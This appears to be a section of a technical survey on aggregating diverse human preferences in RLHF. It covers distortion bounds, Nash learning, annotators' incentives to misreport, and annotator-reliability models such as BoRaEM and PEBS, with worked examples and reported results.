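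Changing the data can also make the fit respect unanimity. With linear utilities, the difference between two responses' features gives their comparison a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if the comparisons have equal lengths and cover all directions uniformly, and at least two annotators' weights point in different directions, the fit respects unanimity even for pairs nobody has compared. For fitted weights of a given length, how well the fit matches an annotator then depends only on the angle between the fitted weights and the annotator's. If a change that everyone wanted lowered the fitted utility, turning the fitted weights towards that change would bring them closer to every annotator's, so they couldn't have been the best fit.

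Even with uniform directions, unanimity can fail if comparisons are longer in some directions than in others. The lengths can vary, within limits, if they vary in the same way in every direction and for every annotator. A developer can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length during fitting, but covering the directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons this would take. The number could be very large when there are hundreds or thousands of features.

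Even perfectly uniform data don't guarantee that the fit follows majorities. The four-response example, whose directions are far from uniform, shows how a fit can respect unanimity but go against a majority. If we rescale every difference to length 1, the fit puts D above C, as all three annotators want, but it also puts B above A by 0.40, although two of the three prefer A. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that following majorities is always desirable here. If 51% of annotators share one set of weights and 49% share another, majority consistency requires the fit to copy the 51% exactly, and to switch completely if two people in a hundred change sides, whereas a developer may prefer weights between the two.

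Ge and colleagues propose a different rule that satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top, at each position picking the response that beats the most others by majority vote, provided that some linear utility could put it there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule assumes that each annotator's ranking comes from some set of weights. It also determines only the order of the responses. Many sets of utilities would give the same order, so the rule doesn't provide meaningful gaps between utilities, which training a language model requires.

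### Violations in real rankings

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how often a linear fit breaks these conditions in practice. They used data from an online deliberation experiment in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 questions, giving 2,000 statements, and described each statement with 768 numbers from a pretrained text encoder.

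| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues' method | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Their method adds a separate correction to each statement's utility. It looks for the weights that need the smallest total correction to order every unanimous and majority pair correctly, with an extra penalty when the weights alone don't do so. If the majorities form a cycle, the method drops some of them. After fitting, it keeps only the weights, because a new response wouldn't have a correction.

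So a fit to real people's rankings does reverse some unanimous preferences, but not many. The 22.71% partly reflects a difference in aims. The Bradley–Terry fit takes account of margins, so it may give up a three-to-two majority to fit a four-to-one majority better, while the new method treats both the same. Nasipuri and colleagues also counted reversals on the rankings they had used for fitting, so the results show that much better weights existed for those 2,000 statements, but not that these weights would do better on new ones. Because the text encoder was frozen, we can't infer from these figures how often a fully trained reward model makes these mistakes.

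### When does the fit follow the majority?

Separate utilities preserve unanimous preferences but not always majority preferences. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators ranked three responses A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A. The pairwise majorities give the consistent order A, B, C, but the fit ranks B first.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why training on comparisons works so well if it violates conditions like this one. Dong and colleagues summarise the paper's favourable result: if a single annotator labels each pair, the fit follows the majority on every pair whenever the majorities are consistent, and ranks first any response that beats all the others. With one label per pair, an item's total wins are the number of opponents it beat. If the labels agree with some order, the top item has the most wins, the next has one fewer, and so on,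 so the fitted utilities follow the same order.

The condition is realistic, since many datasets have one label per pair. But the majority on each pair is then just one annotator's choice. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a single label will favour B 40% of the time. With ten responses and a 60% majority on every pair, the chance that all 45 labels match the population's majority preferences is $0.6^{45}$, about one in ten billion. So although the result shows that the fit won't contradict a consistent set of labels, provided each response has its own utility, the fit may not recover what most people want.

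If there are several labels per pair, a developer can get the same guarantee by fitting the majority labels instead of the individual votes. But Ge and colleagues prove that any method that produces a linear utility using only the majority label for each pair must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. Such a method treats a unanimous preference the same as a 51% majority, so when a linear utility can't satisfy both, it has no basis for keeping the unanimous one.

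### Measuring the loss of average welfare

A fit that follows every majority can still make people worse off on average, because majorities don't show how much people care. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss with a quantity called distortion:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{highest average utility any language model could achieve}}{\text{average utility of the language model the method produces}}$$

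Distortion is measured in the worst case over all populations, assuming unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average welfare.

They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, choosing $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\gamma(u_x - u_y))$. The reliability parameter $\gamma$, which they call a temperature and write as $\beta$, is the same for everyone. The randomness in people's choices makes a useful bound possible. If everyone always chose the response they valued more, we could not learn from comparisons how strongly people felt, and the distortion could be unlimited.

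The results depend on how much the logistic curve bends, measured by the ratio introduced earlier:

$$R = \frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}}$$

| $\gamma$ | Chance of choosing the best response over the worst | Lower bound for every method | Upper bound for the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

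The lower bound is $R$ for every method that gets one comparison from each person, if there are many possible responses. It comes from extending the earlier example, in which 4.8% of annotators cared a lot and the rest hardly at all, to more responses. With $\gamma = 5$, the 4.8% value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value A at 0 and everything else at 0.02. Every pair splits evenly, so no method can tell which response is A. A's average utility is 0.048 and every other response's is 0.019, so a random pick among many responses will almost always get about 1/2.53 of the best average.

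The true worst case for the pooled fit is somewhere between $R$ and $R^2$. Gölz and colleagues prove that it is strictly above $R$ with three or more responses, and that for large $\gamma$ it is at least about $\gamma$, twice the lower bound.

These ratios depend on what a utility of zero means. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities in the example would change the averages to 1.048 and 1.019 and reduce the ratio from 2.53 to 1.03, without changing the outcome of any comparison. Distortion is therefore a reasonable measure if zero stands for a worthless response, but a developer couldn't estimate it from comparisons alone. Gölz and colleagues' results are also worst-case theorems and don't measure distortion in a trained language model. The closest evidence from a trained reward model is the earlier test with simulated users, where the loss of about 4 percentage points in agreement with mean utility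 was far from the worst case.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lower bound without fitting a utility. It uses a model of how often people prefer one response to another, and treats training as a game between two language models, each scored by how often its responses are preferred to the other's. The solution is a language model whose responses are preferred at least half the time, on average, to those of any other language model. In practice, developers approximate this solution by training the language model against versions of itself.

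If one response beats every other by a majority, Nash learning always chooses it. In the 60/40 example, it chooses A over B. In a symmetric three-way cycle, it chooses each response a third of the time. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

The proof of its distortion bound is short. Write $W(x)$ for the average utility of $x$, which can be a response or a language model. Gölz and colleagues show that the pooled win rate $p_{xy}$ of $x$ over $y$ satisfies

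$$p_{xy} - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{4}\left(W(x) - \frac{W(y)}{R}\right)$$

They get this by replacing the logistic curve with straight lines that bound it. Let $x$ be the language model from Nash learning and $y$ the one with the highest average utility. Since $x$ beats $y$ at least half the time, the left-hand side can't be negative. So $W(y)$ is at most $R\,W(x)$, and the distortion is at most $R$.

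The same argument gives a weaker bound for the pooled fit, because the response it ranks first does not necessarily beat the best one. We know only that it has a higher average win rate against the pool of opponents. The proof therefore has to compare both responses with that pool, which uses the inequality twice and makes the bound $R^2$.

Despite its better guarantee, Nash learning can't detect how strong a preference is. In the earlier example, where 80% of annotators preferred B by 1 and 20% preferred A by 5, it would choose B even though A has the higher mean utility. The pooled fit does the same, because with only two responses both methods favour the one that wins more often. Nash learning does better in the worst case because other responses don't distort its comparison of any two. It also has a defect that the Borda rule lacks. According to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and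 colleagues, 2025), moving a response up in some people's rankings can make Nash learning choose it less often.

### Why staying close to the original model makes things worse

The analysis so far assumes that the developer can choose any response. Normally, a penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, and this penalty can make the pooled fit's distortion much larger.

The earlier example with three responses shows why. A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0 and 5 for 97% of annotators, and 0, 5 and 0 for the other 3%. When nearly all the comparisons involve C, the fit wrongly puts B above A. If the developer can choose any response, this error is harmless, because C is the best response and also has the highest fitted utility.

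But suppose the original language model produces A and B about equally often and almost never produces C. The penalty may then rule out a large shift to C, while a complete shift to A or B incurs only a small penalty. If so, the developer has to choose between A and B, and chooses B because its fitted utility is higher. A's mean utility is 0.97 and B's is 0.15, a ratio of 6.5, which is already above the limit of 6.42 that applies when the developer can choose any response. Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the distortion can grow exponentially with $\gamma$. If the developer also chooses the two responses in each pair in a correlated way, the distortion has no limit.

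Nash learning keeps its bound of $R$ in all these cases, because its solution must be preferred at least half the time over every language model within the limit, including the best one.

The example requires a big mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the original model tends to produce. Developers mostly avoid this mismatch when they collect comparisons on their current model's responses, which is another reason to prefer fresh comparisons. It is more likely when comparisons reuse old data or include responses from other companies' models. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad the pooled fit can be when there is no mismatch at all.

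### Guarantees for groups of users

A good average across the population can hide a bad result for some group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the theory to language models that know something about their users and can respond differently to each.

Training separately for each group works if the groups don't overlap. But a user may be a student, a programmer and a French speaker, and can still receive only one response. $K$ overlapping groups can form up to $2^K$ combinations, too many to train separately. Brodkey and colleagues' method keeps one distribution of responses per group. For each user, it combines the distributions for that user's groups and updates them from a single comparison by the user. With enough data, its distortion is at most $R$ for every group simultaneously, measured against the best fixed distribution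 for that group. The data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users.

For groups unrelated to people's preferences, $R$ is still the best possible guarantee. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the limit on departing from the original model allows it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

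Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both are close to 1, so neither method came near the theoretical worst cases on this problem, which is much easier than training a language model.

### Why annotators can gain by misreporting

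All these guarantees assume that annotators report their true preferences. But in the 60/40 example, the majority can put its favourite first by misreporting. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has a five-person version of that example, in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green.

Suppose each person compares every pair once, and the three who like blue either answer honestly or pretend to prefer green to red:

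| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins with honest answers | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Wins if the three misreport | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Misreporting moves blue from second place to first, although blue has no more wins than before. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, honest answers would make red about 20 times as likely as blue, while the false ones make blue more than 200 times as likely as red. The drawback for the annotators who misreport is that green, their least favourite, rises to second.

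Methods designed for diverse annotators can be easier to exploit. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that annotators can gain by misreporting under two such methods. For one of them, which maximises a cautious estimate of total welfare, it constructs a case in which a single dishonest annotator makes the resulting language model almost as bad as possible. This is a theoretical worst case, not an observation from a trained model. It also doesn't carry over directly to the plain sum of log-likelihoods, where each label changes one win, so one annotator among a thousand who all give the same number of labels can change only a close result.

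Kim and colleagues point out that if the language model always produces the response with the highest utility, small changes in a close contest can reverse its output. If 50.1% of people prefer X and 49.9% prefer Y, it will always produce X, but it would always produce Y if a few people changed their answers. The usual penalty softens this effect for the pooled fit. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, a 50.1% win rate makes X only about 4% more likely than Y.

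#### What resistant methods give up

The simplest way to remove the incentive to misreport is to pick an annotator at random and give the response they rank first, which voting theorists call random dictatorship. Nobody can gain by lying, because an annotator's answer matters only if they are picked, and then they do best by naming their real favourite. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a method with this property.

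But random dictatorship uses only each user's first choice. Suppose half of all users love a blunt answer and hate a gentle one, the other half feel the opposite, and everyone likes an answer in between nearly as much as their favorite. Random dictatorship will never choose the answer in between.

Random dictatorship also can't be calculated from pooled win rates, as Kim and colleagues point out. Two annotators with the rankings B > A > C and C > A > B produce the same win rates as two with the rankings A > B > C and C > B > A, but random dictatorship chooses B half the time in the first case and never in the second.

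Pooled win rates do limit how many people could rank each response first. If A beats B in only 30% of comparisons, for example, at most 30% of people can rank A first. Kim and colleagues work out which shares of first choices are consistent with the win rates, and use them to produce each response roughly in proportion to the number of people who might rank it first. A group that misreports can then increase its influence only up to a limit that depends on its size. However, a response that beats every other by a majority no longer wins outright. Their method has a setting that adjusts the balance between proportionality and favoring such a response.

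Another approach is to fit each annotator's utilities separately and take the median, which the *Algorithmic Impact* paper describes as approximately proof against misreporting. In the earlier example, three annotators had utility gaps between X and Y of 2.20, 1.39 and −2.20. The median is 1.39, and annotator 3 can't lower it by pretending to dislike X even more. But the median also ignores how strongly annotator 3 really dislikes X. If two annotators preferred X by 0.1 and the third preferred Y by 5, the median would still favour X, although the mean would favour Y by 1.6. The method also needs more labels from each annotator than most datasets have.

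## Does it help to give each annotator a reliability or a scale?

A simpler remedy than fitting separate utilities is to keep one shared utility and add a number for each annotator that describes how closely their choices follow it. A careless annotator's labels then count for less than a careful one's. But the model can represent disagreement between annotators only as unreliability.

### Two formulas for an unreliable annotator

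Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed a model now called Crowd-BT. It gives annotator $k$ a probability $\eta_k$ of answering according to the shared utility. The rest of the time, the annotator answers as if every utility had the opposite sign:

$$P(k \text{ chooses } a \text{ over } b) = \eta_k\,\sigma(u_a-u_b) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(u_b-u_a)$$

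The other common choice, the Boltzmann-rational model, multiplies the utility difference by the reliability parameter $\gamma_k$ introduced earlier:

$$P(k \text{ chooses } a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k\,(u_a-u_b)\big)$$

The plain sum of log-likelihoods is the special case in which every $\eta_k$ or every $\gamma_k$ is 1.

| Annotator | Crowd-BT | Boltzmann-rational |
|---|---|---|
| Careless, close to tossing a coin | $\eta_k$ near 0.5 | $\gamma_k$ near 0 |
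| Decisive, more consistent than Bradley–Terry predicts | No suitable value, since $\eta_k$ stops at 1 | $\gamma_k$ above 1 |
| Contrary, usually picks the item with lower utility | $\eta_k$ near 0 | $\gamma_k$ negative |

The two formulas also give different predictions for easy questions. An annotator with $\eta_k = 0.8$ and an annotator with $\gamma_k = 0.57$ both choose the better item 64% of the time when the utility gap is 1. When the gap is 4, the first chooses it 79% of the time and the second 91%. Under Crowd-BT, an annotator's accuracy cannot exceed $\eta_k$, however large the gap. This suits someone who sometimes stops reading or clicks the wrong button, while the multiplier suits someone who pays attention but misses subtle differences.

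Some models describe the lapses in more detail. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) introduced *FactorBT*, in which an annotator who isn't judging the items follows a personal habit, such as picking whatever is on the left. A cruder option is to assume the same lapse rate for everybody. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an influential 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues that did this, assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time.

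The multiplier can also depend on the question rather than the person. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers it for questions where a cognitive bias is likely to distort people's judgement.

### How much influence a multiplier gives

Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the gradient for the utility of item $a$ becomes

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_a} = \sum_k \gamma_k \big[\text{wins } k \text{ gave } a - \text{wins the model expected } k \text{ to give } a\big]$$

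A multiplier of zero therefore removes an annotator's influence on the utilities, and a negative one reverses the effect of their votes.

Near an even split, the information in a label is proportional to the square of the annotator's multiplier, $\gamma_k^2$, so one label from an annotator with a multiplier of 3 carries as much information as nine from an annotator with a multiplier of 1. If a tenth of the annotators have a multiplier of 3 and everyone else has 1, that tenth supplies half the information about closely matched items. This is efficient if everyone is estimating the same quantity, but if the developer wanted to represent all the annotators, it shifts a lot of influence to people who happen to be decisive.

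If two annotators share one utility and differ only in their multipliers, the ratio of their log-odds is the same on every pair. Suppose their multipliers are 3 and 1/3, as in an earlier example. Their log-odds are 3 and 0.33 on a pair with a utility gap of 1, and 6 and 0.67 on a pair with a gap of 2. The ratio is nine to one in both cases, so it can be estimated from their choices without knowing the true utilities. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) uses this to estimate utilities and multipliers jointly from several annotators. The method needs no extra calibration data, but it recovers only the ratios between multipliers, and only if the annotators do share their utilities. If the ratio changes from pair to pair by more than noise would explain, that is evidence against a shared utility.

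The 2023 survey points out that one cannot identify the absolute size of a multiplier without a reward function whose values are already known. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gets such values from money. If people compare two options that come with different payments, the known difference in payment shows how strongly their choices respond to a unit of utility. Nobody has an equally natural unit of known value for chatbot responses.

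### Fitting utilities and multipliers together

The plain joint log-likelihood has a single peak, but adding multipliers destroys this property. If we reverse the sign of every utility and every multiplier, each product $\gamma_k(u_a-u_b)$ stays the same, so the likelihood does too. Halfway between these two solutions, all the utilities and multipliers are zero, and the model gives every label a probability of 1/2. A concave function is at least as high halfway between two equally high points as it is at those points. The log-likelihood is therefore not concave unless probabilities of 1/2 fit the data as well as anything else.

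Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, introduced an algorithm called BoRaEM for this problem. For comparison $i$ by annotator $k$, let $d_i$ be the utility of the chosen item minus that of the other. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set all utilities to 0 and all multipliers to 0.8.
2. Replace each comparison's log-likelihood with a parabola that touches it at the current fit and lies below it everywhere else. With $z_i = \gamma_k d_i$, the parabola's curvature is $c_i = \tanh(z_i/2)/(2z_i)$, or 1/4 when $z_i$ is 0.
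3. Hold the multipliers fixed and find the utilities that maximise the sum of the parabolas. This only requires solving a set of linear equations.
4. Hold the utilities fixed and update each multiplier to
$$\gamma_k = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i c_i d_i^2}$$
where the sums cover annotator $k$'s comparisons.
5. Alternate between the two updates several times, fix the scale, and return to step 2 until the log-likelihood stops improving.

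The parabolas lie below the true curve and touch it at the current fit, so any step that raises them raises the likelihood by at least as much. The numerator in step 4 determines the sign of an annotator's multiplier. The multiplier is positive if the items the annotator chose have a higher total current utility than the items they rejected.

The scale needs fixing because doubling every utility and halving every multiplier leaves the model's predictions unchanged. BoRaEM sets the average utility to 0 and the root-mean-square utility to 1, then adjusts the multipliers to compensate. This doesn't affect how items rank, but it matters if a developer uses the utilities to train a language model. The developer then has to choose the penalty strength, $\beta$, for a scale set by convention rather than by how often people prefer one response to another.

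BoRaEM also adds small penalties that pull the utilities and multipliers towards zero. These make new annotators look a little like spammers at first, because the default penalty cuts an annotator's multiplier by roughly a third when they have given only five labels, and by about a tenth when they have given twenty.

Shejole and colleagues prove that the likelihood rises at every round and that the algorithm converges to a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the global maximum. They also prove that each round's updates come close to the best solution for that round's parabolas, but the theorem assumes utilities between −0.1 and 0.1. In that range, even an annotator with a multiplier of 1 would choose the best item over the worst only 55% of the time. The experiments are better evidence that the method works on ordinary data.

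### What the extra parameter gains

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two datasets with known right answers. In FaceAge, 4,091 annotators made 250,249 comparisons, each time choosing the older of two people from photographs of their faces. In the other, 624 annotators made 11,763 comparisons of passages by reading difficulty. Accuracy here is the share of pairs that the fitted utilities order correctly, judged by the people's actual ages or the passages' standard reading levels.

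| Method | FaceAge | Reading difficulty | Running time on FaceAge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 seconds |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 seconds |
| Multipliers fitted by gradient descent | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 seconds |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% | 6.6 seconds |

The method in the third row uses the same formula as BoRaEM. Jin and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry–Luce model, together with a version based on Thurstone's curve. The two methods are almost equally accurate, so BoRaEM's main advantage is speed.

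On FaceAge, the multipliers corrected the order of only one pair in 500. The dataset already excluded annotators who failed on pairs with a large age difference, so a reliability parameter had less to correct. On reading difficulty, the multipliers gained 1.55 percentage points, and Crowd-BT did slightly better.

The differences were larger when the researchers added artificial spammers to the data. Some chose at random, some always favoured one side of the screen, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. On average, spammers made as many comparisons as real annotators. As spammers rose to 44% of all annotators, methods with a multiplier held up best on FaceAge, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while plain Bradley–Terry became much less accurate.

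Spammers who reverse the honest annotators' choices do more damage than those who choose at random. Suppose honest annotators choose the better item 90% of the time. If 44% of annotators choose at random, the better item's pooled win rate falls to 72%, but it still wins clearly. If the same number reverse the honest annotators' choices, the rate falls to 55%. A model with negative multipliers can flip the reversed answers back and use them.

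Estimating a parameter for every annotator can make the results worse when labels are scarce. In simulations with 500 annotators, none of whom deliberately reversed their answers, plain Bradley–Terry beat the more elaborate models on the smallest datasets, which had about four comparisons per annotator. A public leaderboard where the average visitor votes fewer than three times has even less data per person. HelpSteer3 has 20 to 30 judgements per annotator, comparable to the average of 19 in the reading data.

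The gains on both datasets agree with the result by Xie and colleagues for annotators who differ only in expertise. Age has a right answer, so an annotator who consistently disagrees with the others about it is probably making mistakes. But an annotator who consistently disagrees about how long a chatbot's answer should be may simply have a different preference.

### How an honest dissenter gets a negative multiplier

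Suppose three annotators compare a long, a medium and a short response. All three follow Bradley–Terry, and each compares every pair equally often. Annotators 1 and 2 like detail, while annotator 3 likes brevity equally strongly.

| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities of annotators 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Utilities of annotator 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain joint fit | 0.28 | 0 | −0.28 |
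| Fit with multipliers | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |

In the plain fit, annotator 3's votes reduce the utility gap between the long and short responses from 2 to 0.55. The responses the majority prefers still get the higher utility.

If BoRaEM starts from its usual values, with every multiplier at 0.8, and solves for the utilities first, it gets 0.34, 0 and −0.34 (ignoring the small penalties). These utilities already lean towards the majority. Annotators 1 and 2 mostly chose items that now have higher utilities, so the next update raises their multipliers to 2.4. Annotator 3 mostly chose items with lower utilities, so that multiplier drops to −2.4. After more rounds and the change of scale, the multipliers settle at 0.82, 0.82 and −0.82.

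These values reproduce everyone's choices perfectly, but annotator 3's votes now count in favour of long responses. In terms of annotator 1's choices, the gap between long and short is 2 again, as it would be without annotator 3. More votes for short responses from annotator 3 would only strengthen the evidence in the fit that long is better.

A negative multiplier can be useful if someone's tastes really are the reverse of everyone else's, because each of their choices is then informative about what the others would want. But people who disagree about length usually agree about many other things, so reversing a dissenter's votes can contradict a preference that everybody shares. Suppose a fourth response is the short one with a factual error corrected, and only annotator 3 compares the two. Annotator 3 chooses the corrected version 90% of the time, as annotators 1 and 2 would have done.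 With a multiplier of −0.82, the fit places the corrected version 2.7 below the one with the error, whereas the plain sum would have placed it 2.2 above.

#### Nothing in the likelihood identifies the reliable annotators

The mirror-image solution has utilities of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 and multipliers of −0.82, −0.82 and 0.82. It fits equally well, but annotator 3 is now the reliable one. BoRaEM starts every multiplier at a positive value to select between the two solutions, which amounts to assuming that most labels are right.

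As in the plain sum, the outcome depends on the number of labels rather than the number of people. If annotator 3 gives three times as many labels as each of the others, the first set of utilities favours short responses. Annotators 1 and 2 then get the negative multipliers, even though they are two thirds of the group.

With only two items, even the size of the multipliers is arbitrary. The earlier annotators who chose X over Y nine, eight and one times out of ten had separate gaps of 2.20, 1.39 and −2.20. A shared gap of 1 with those three numbers as multipliers reproduces their choices exactly, but so does a shared gap of −1 with the signs reversed, so the fit doesn't determine whether X or Y is better.

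#### A different taste can look like no taste

An annotator can lose influence even if their preferences aren't opposite to the others'. Suppose there are four responses, one for each combination of accurate or inaccurate and short or long. Annotators 1 and 2 care only about accuracy, and annotator 3 cares only about brevity. If two responses differ in the quality an annotator cares about, the annotator picks the one they prefer 88% of the time. Otherwise, they pick either response with equal probability.

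If all three annotators give equal numbers of labels, the fitted utility depends only on accuracy and annotator 3 gets a multiplier of zero. Someone who clicks at random would get the same multiplier. Annotator 3 is as consistent as the other two, but annotator 3's choices are random relative to the shared utility.

If annotator 3 gives three times as many labels as each of the others, the best fit depends only on brevity and the other two annotators get zeros. If annotator 3 gives twice as many, the accuracy solution and the brevity solution are separate peaks of the same height, and which one the algorithm finds depends on where it starts.

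### What could tell spam from dissent

A multiplier summarises how well an annotator's choices match the shared utility. To find out why they don't match, a developer needs other evidence:

| Annotator | Same pair asked again | Pairs where everyone should agree | Same pair with the sides swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Same choice half the time | Half right | No pattern |
| Always clicks one side | Same choice | Half right | Switches to the other response |
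| Reverses every answer | Mostly the same choice | Mostly wrong | Keeps the same response |
| Honestly dissents | Mostly the same choice | Mostly right | Keeps the same response |

Repeated questions expose random clicking, but they can't separate the last two rows. Someone who has misread the instructions and always picks the *worse* response is as consistent as someone with unusual tastes. Check questions whose answers don't depend on taste can separate them, such as a choice between a correct answer and the same answer with its key fact garbled. An annotator who does well on these but gets a negative multiplier on the other questions is probably a dissenter.

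If a developer writes the check questions from the majority's answers to contested questions, dissenters will fail them and the test will be circular. FaceAge could base its check questions on large age differences because age isn't a matter of opinion.

It also helps to look at where an annotator disagrees with the others. Someone who reverses every answer will disagree on code, poetry and medical questions alike. If the disagreement is confined to a few subjects, or if a group of annotators shares it, a single multiplier is the wrong model, and it is better to give annotators their own utilities.

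### Preventing reversed votes

One precaution is to rule out negative values. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that annotator $k$ makes an informed judgement with probability $q_k$ and otherwise tosses a coin:

$$P(k \text{ chooses } a \text{ over } b) = q_k\,\sigma(u_a-u_b) + (1-q_k)\,\tfrac12$$

This is Crowd-BT with $\eta_k = (1+q_k)/2$, so $\eta_k$ can't fall below one half. In the example about length, the best value of $q_k$ for annotator 3 would be zero, so the fit would ignore their votes instead of reversing them. This prevents the mistake with the corrected response, but annotator 3 still has no influence on the shared utility.

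The method also discounts unexpected votes from annotators with high estimated reliability. At each round it calculates the probability that each vote was informed. Suppose $q_k$ is 0.5 and the current utilities give $a$ a 90% chance against $b$. A vote for $a$ was informed with probability $0.45/(0.45+0.25)$, or 64%. A vote for $b$ was informed with probability $0.05/(0.05+0.25)$, or 17%. The vote for $b$ therefore gets about a quarter as much weight in the next update. This is sensible if surprising votes tend to be slips, but it also automatically reduces the weight of minority votes on contested questions.

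Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, took more care to preserve disagreement. Eight psychiatric experts rated possible answers to 57 ambiguous questions, such as how urgently a patient needs care. The researchers assumed that most differences between the experts were legitimate, since some clinicians are stricter than others. They converted the ratings into comparisons and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an offset and a multiplier for each expert. They kept the multipliers between 0.5 and 2, so no expert's ratings could be ignored or reversed, and no multiplier could be more than four times another. A penalty pulls the multipliers towards 1, so the model treats an expert with few ratings as ordinarily reliable, whereas BoRaEM would treat the same expert's reliability as doubtful.

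This model always ranked the question writer's preferred answer among the top three of five, while plain Bradley–Terry sometimes ranked it last. The researchers acknowledge that this is not an ideal measure, since the questions were meant to have several defensible answers.

#### Reliability weights in language-model training

Huang and colleagues use reliability weighting to train language models. They assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference, which may be a tie, and estimate how often each annotator reports it correctly. They then train on the inferred preferences, with less weight on comparisons where reliable annotators disagree. A comparison gets a weight of 0.5 when annotators split evenly and can get almost 1 when they all agree.

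The paper describes the hidden preference as a statistical summary that isn't meant to impose one correct answer, but the annotators' reliability scores depend on how often they match it. In a simplified version without ties, if the same two of five annotators disagree with the other three every time, their scores fall towards zero and their votes disappear from the measure of disagreement. Each three-to-two split is then treated as unanimous and gets full weight. The method is designed to be cautious about contested comparisons, yet it would be least so where the disagreement is most stable.

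### Offsets and slopes for ratings

Many datasets contain ratings as well as comparisons, and people use rating scales differently. One person's 60 out of 100 is another's 85. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this without changing the shared utility. The method takes the output $r$ of a trained reward model and predicts annotator $k$'s rating as

$$\text{rating} = s_k\, r + o_k + \text{error}$$

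The offset $o_k$ is higher for generous raters. The slope $s_k$ is larger for raters who spread their ratings out, so it is similar to a multiplier.

Estimating a separate line for everyone is unreliable when some people gave only a few ratings. PEBS therefore uses partial pooling, which moves each person's estimate towards the group's:

$$\text{final estimate} = \omega_k \times \text{own estimate} + (1-\omega_k)\times\text{group estimate}, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_k}$$

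Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values across people and $V_k$ is the sampling variance of person $k$'s own estimate, which falls as they give more ratings.

Raj tested this on PRISM, where participants scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Participants' offsets had a standard deviation of about 11 points, while single ratings had an error of about 23.5 points. The weight on the offset estimated from a person's own ratings, $\omega_k$, is therefore about 0.51 after five ratings and 0.81 after twenty. If someone's first five ratings suggest an offset 20 points above average, PEBS shrinks this to about 10 points.

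| Prediction for 1,394 participants | Typical error, in points | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

PEBS has a lower error than the shared line because it corrects that line's consistent errors in predicting generous and harsh raters' scores. It also does better than the separate lines because it doesn't treat a few unusual ratings as a lasting habit. The improvement falls to 5.88% when Raj tests on whole conversations that weren't used to fit the method, which is closer to real use.

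Accuracy at predicting which of two responses a person prefers was 68.34% with both the shared line and PEBS. If a participant's line has a positive slope, it keeps the reward model's order of any two responses, so the predicted preference stays the same. Only one of the 1,394 participants had a negative slope, and that did not change the measured accuracy.

Most of the improvement in predicted ratings would also not help with comparisons. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for the slopes alone. The offset cancels when one person compares two responses, because it adds the same amount to both.

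Each annotator's slope can still change how confident a prediction is. Raj reports that the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out comparisons fell by 5.7% on average, although the typical pair hardly changed and the gain came from a minority of users. Better-calibrated reward gaps can matter when a developer trains a language model on them, but they won't help someone whose favourite response the reward model ranks second.

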